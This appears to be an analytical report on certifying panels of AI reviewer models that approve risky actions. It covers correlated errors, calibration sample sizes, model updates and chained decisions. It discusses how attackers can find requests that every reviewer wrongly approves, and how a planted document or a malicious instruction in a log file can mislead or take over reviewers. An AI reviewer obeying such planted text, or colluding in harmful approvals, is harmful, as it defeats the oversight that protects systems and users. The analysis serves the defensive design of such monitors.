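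Simulations often fill this gap with an assumption. In one by Sasahara and colleagues, 14 advisers were each right 70% of the time. All 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million cases if their errors were independent, but 1.5% of the time if their hidden scores had a correlation of 0.5. In a similar simulation of their cloud prototype, He and Yu found that unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at 0.5 and 2.6% at 0.75. Both simulations draw the hidden scores from a normal distribution, so the choice of correlation determines how often many reviewers are wrong at once. Real reviewers may fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest, as the models in Chen's test did.

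Adding reviewers doesn't remove the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues show that, for an error rate r and a correlation ρ, a committee of any size can return a wrong majority at least ρr of the time. One example is a committee whose members all copy a single verdict in a share ρ of cases and judge independently in the rest. With r = 0.2 and ρ = 0.39, all its members would be wrong together on at least 7.8% of bad requests. At an accepted risk of 5%, e would then equal the number of honest reviewers, and no quorum could work. Large groups can avoid this minimum error rate if the average covariance between voters shrinks towards zero as the group grows, according to research reviewed in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (Braha and de Aguiar, 2026). New reviewers would therefore have to be almost independent of most existing ones.

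### The cost of calibration

The company can avoid this problem by counting mass errors directly. For f = 1 and a quorum of six, a mass error occurs when five or more honest reviewers approve the same bad request. The company can give the reviewers requests already known to be bad and count how often this happens. This requires no assumption about how the reviewers' errors are related, but it takes many test requests.

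If mass errors have probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With no mass errors in n cases, the company can therefore be 95% confident that their rate is below about 3/n. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no trial participant has had, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 labelled bad requests with no mass errors. A single mass error would raise the number needed to about 47,000.

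The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for patients of different ages. If the 30,000 requests covered ten types equally, they would support a claim of only 1 in 1,000 for each type. Repeated runs of the same scenario don't count as new cases. The 600 unsafe runs in He and Yu's prototype test came from 120 scenarios, so even if none of these had failed, up to about 2.5% of similar scenarios could still cause failures.

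He and Yu suggest estimating e from labelled tasks with either exact binomial limits, which behave like the rule of three when failures are rare, or bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the original results. Bootstrapping is unreliable for rare events. If at most four reviewers erred on any task in the original sample, no new sample can contain a task on which five did. He and Yu warn that a few hundred examples can't support a claim of one failure in a million.

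Direct calibration works for less demanding targets. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied 746 medical exam questions on which eight samples from one model agreed immediately. The shared answer was wrong on 100 of them. Their system scored each unanimous answer by checking whether the eight explanations supported one another and whether the model kept the answer after reading opposing evidence. It then tried several cut-off scores on labelled questions, using an exact binomial test, corrected for trying several, to check each against an error limit. Of the cut-offs that passed, it kept the one that answered the most questions. With the limit set at 15%, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong.

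This guarantee holds however correlated the samples are, as long as new questions come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. But a 15% limit is 1,500 times as high as 1 in 10,000, and none of the samples was Byzantine. The experiment shows that a company can certify a threshold, but leaves open whether it can certify one strict enough for write access to live data.

### Attackers and model updates

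An attacker can deliberately choose requests that reviewers are likely to approve by mistake. Suppose a company handles 1,000 equally common kinds of bad request, and all eight honest reviewers always approve one kind. On average, all eight wrongly approve only 0.1% of bad requests, but an attacker who discovers that kind can succeed every time.

He and Yu address this by defining a second version of the safety budget, which must hold for the worst bad request in the company's domain. In the example, that budget would be eight and no quorum would work. Their sample calculation instead counts the share of labelled tasks on which wrong approvals exceed e, which gives little information about the worst task. A threshold calibrated this way protects against wrong approvals on the usual mix of requests, but not when someone is searching for exceptions.

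He and Yu also suggest counting reviewers that an attacker can influence as Byzantine. With f = 2 and u = 2, no quorum works for nine reviewers, because agreement requires at least six approvals and progress requires a quorum of no more than five. With u = 1, a quorum of six would work if e were at most three.

Making reviewers expensive to bribe also has limited value. Sun and colleagues consider reviewers whose operators lose a deposit if the reviewers are caught approving bad work. If an attacker needs six approvals and each bribed operator has a 50% chance of losing $1,000, a successful bribery attack costs at least $3,000 on average. But if the attacker can mislead the same reviewers with a planted document for $200 per success, larger deposits won't raise the cost of that attack.

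Updating a model or changing a document collection or tool can make a calibration obsolete, even without an attacker. If nothing changes, the 30-day expiry that He and Yu suggest would still require about 1,000 new labelled bad requests a day to maintain a claim of 1 in 10,000. Nine reviewers would together have to produce 270,000 verdicts a month on those requests, plus more on the good requests needed to estimate u.

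He and Yu also recommend running a small set of test requests continuously to detect updates that a provider doesn't announce. This can reveal changes in individual error rates, which are fairly high, but it is poor at detecting rare mass errors. A set of 300 bad requests has a 95% chance of producing at least one mass error only if the mass-error rate has reached about 1%. If the rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the set would still produce no mass errors about 74% of the time.

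### Repeated and dependent decisions

A small risk per decision adds up. If each decision has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a harmful approval, the chance of at least one in 1,000 decisions is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

To have a 95% chance of avoiding any harmful approval in 1,000 decisions, the company would need a risk of about 1 in 20,000 per decision. Demonstrating a risk this low with the rule of three would take about 58,000 labelled cases without a failure.

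Unlike independent failures, failures that share a cause tend to occur together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the reviewers have a blind spot that causes a harmful approval in 10% of decisions, and otherwise they make no such mistakes. The average risk is 1 in 1,000 per decision, but the chance of any failure in 1,000 decisions is only about 1%. If failures do occur, there will be about 100 of them. The average rate doesn't show whether to prepare for occasional single errors or for a rare run of many.

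Some decisions also depend on earlier ones. Suppose a deployment plan has 50 steps, and each review has at most a 1% chance of approving a harmful step if all earlier approvals were sound. Adding these risks gives at most a 50% chance of approving at least one harmful step, whether or not the risks are independent. If they are independent, the chance is at most 39.5%.

This limit covers only the first mistake. Once the reviewers have wrongly given an account write access, the permissions record lists it as authorised, and later reviewers may treat its edits as routine. Their error rate could then be much higher than the one the company measured on sound records. Even before any mistake, a long series of approved changes may take the system into states that the labelled cases didn't cover. The company can limit the damage by checking the actual system against outside evidence every few steps,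 but how often it needs to check depends on error rates that it would also have to measure.

### Missing measurements and proofs

No published study appears to have measured e and u on real work. He and Yu state that their figures for seven reviewers are invented. Their cloud prototype comes closest, but its scenarios came from templates. They report how often whole panels approved unsafe changes, with a 95% interval of 0% to 0.8%, but not how many reviewers erred on each change. Without those counts, nobody can calculate how a different quorum or an added Byzantine reviewer would have affected the results.

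Researchers could start with the votes that Li and Hai used to fit thresholds without Byzantine reviewers. They could count how many members of any chosen panel err on each item, and so roughly estimate e and u for tasks such as code review. Even if all 1,557 items were bad cases and no mass error occurred, the data could not show that the rate of mass error is below about 0.2%. Estimates for access reviews would also need real, labelled requests.

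He and Yu propose calculating the worst risk compatible with measured error rates and pairwise correlations, but leave this for later work. The calculation looks manageable, because eight honest reviewers have only 256 possible combinations of right and wrong verdicts, and a standard optimisation program could find the answer quickly. As the 29% example suggests, the result would often be too pessimistic to leave any workable quorum. The company would also still have to allow for uncertainty in the measured rates.

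Other gaps are harder to close. The theorems of He and Yu cover one request at a time and don't limit the total harm from a series in which each approval changes the evidence for the next. They also don't provide a way to find the worst request before an attacker does. They treat Byzantine behaviour and honest mistakes as separate, although a single malicious instruction in a log file could take control of one reviewer and mislead several others. A company that measured f and e separately could then underestimate how often both are high on the same request.
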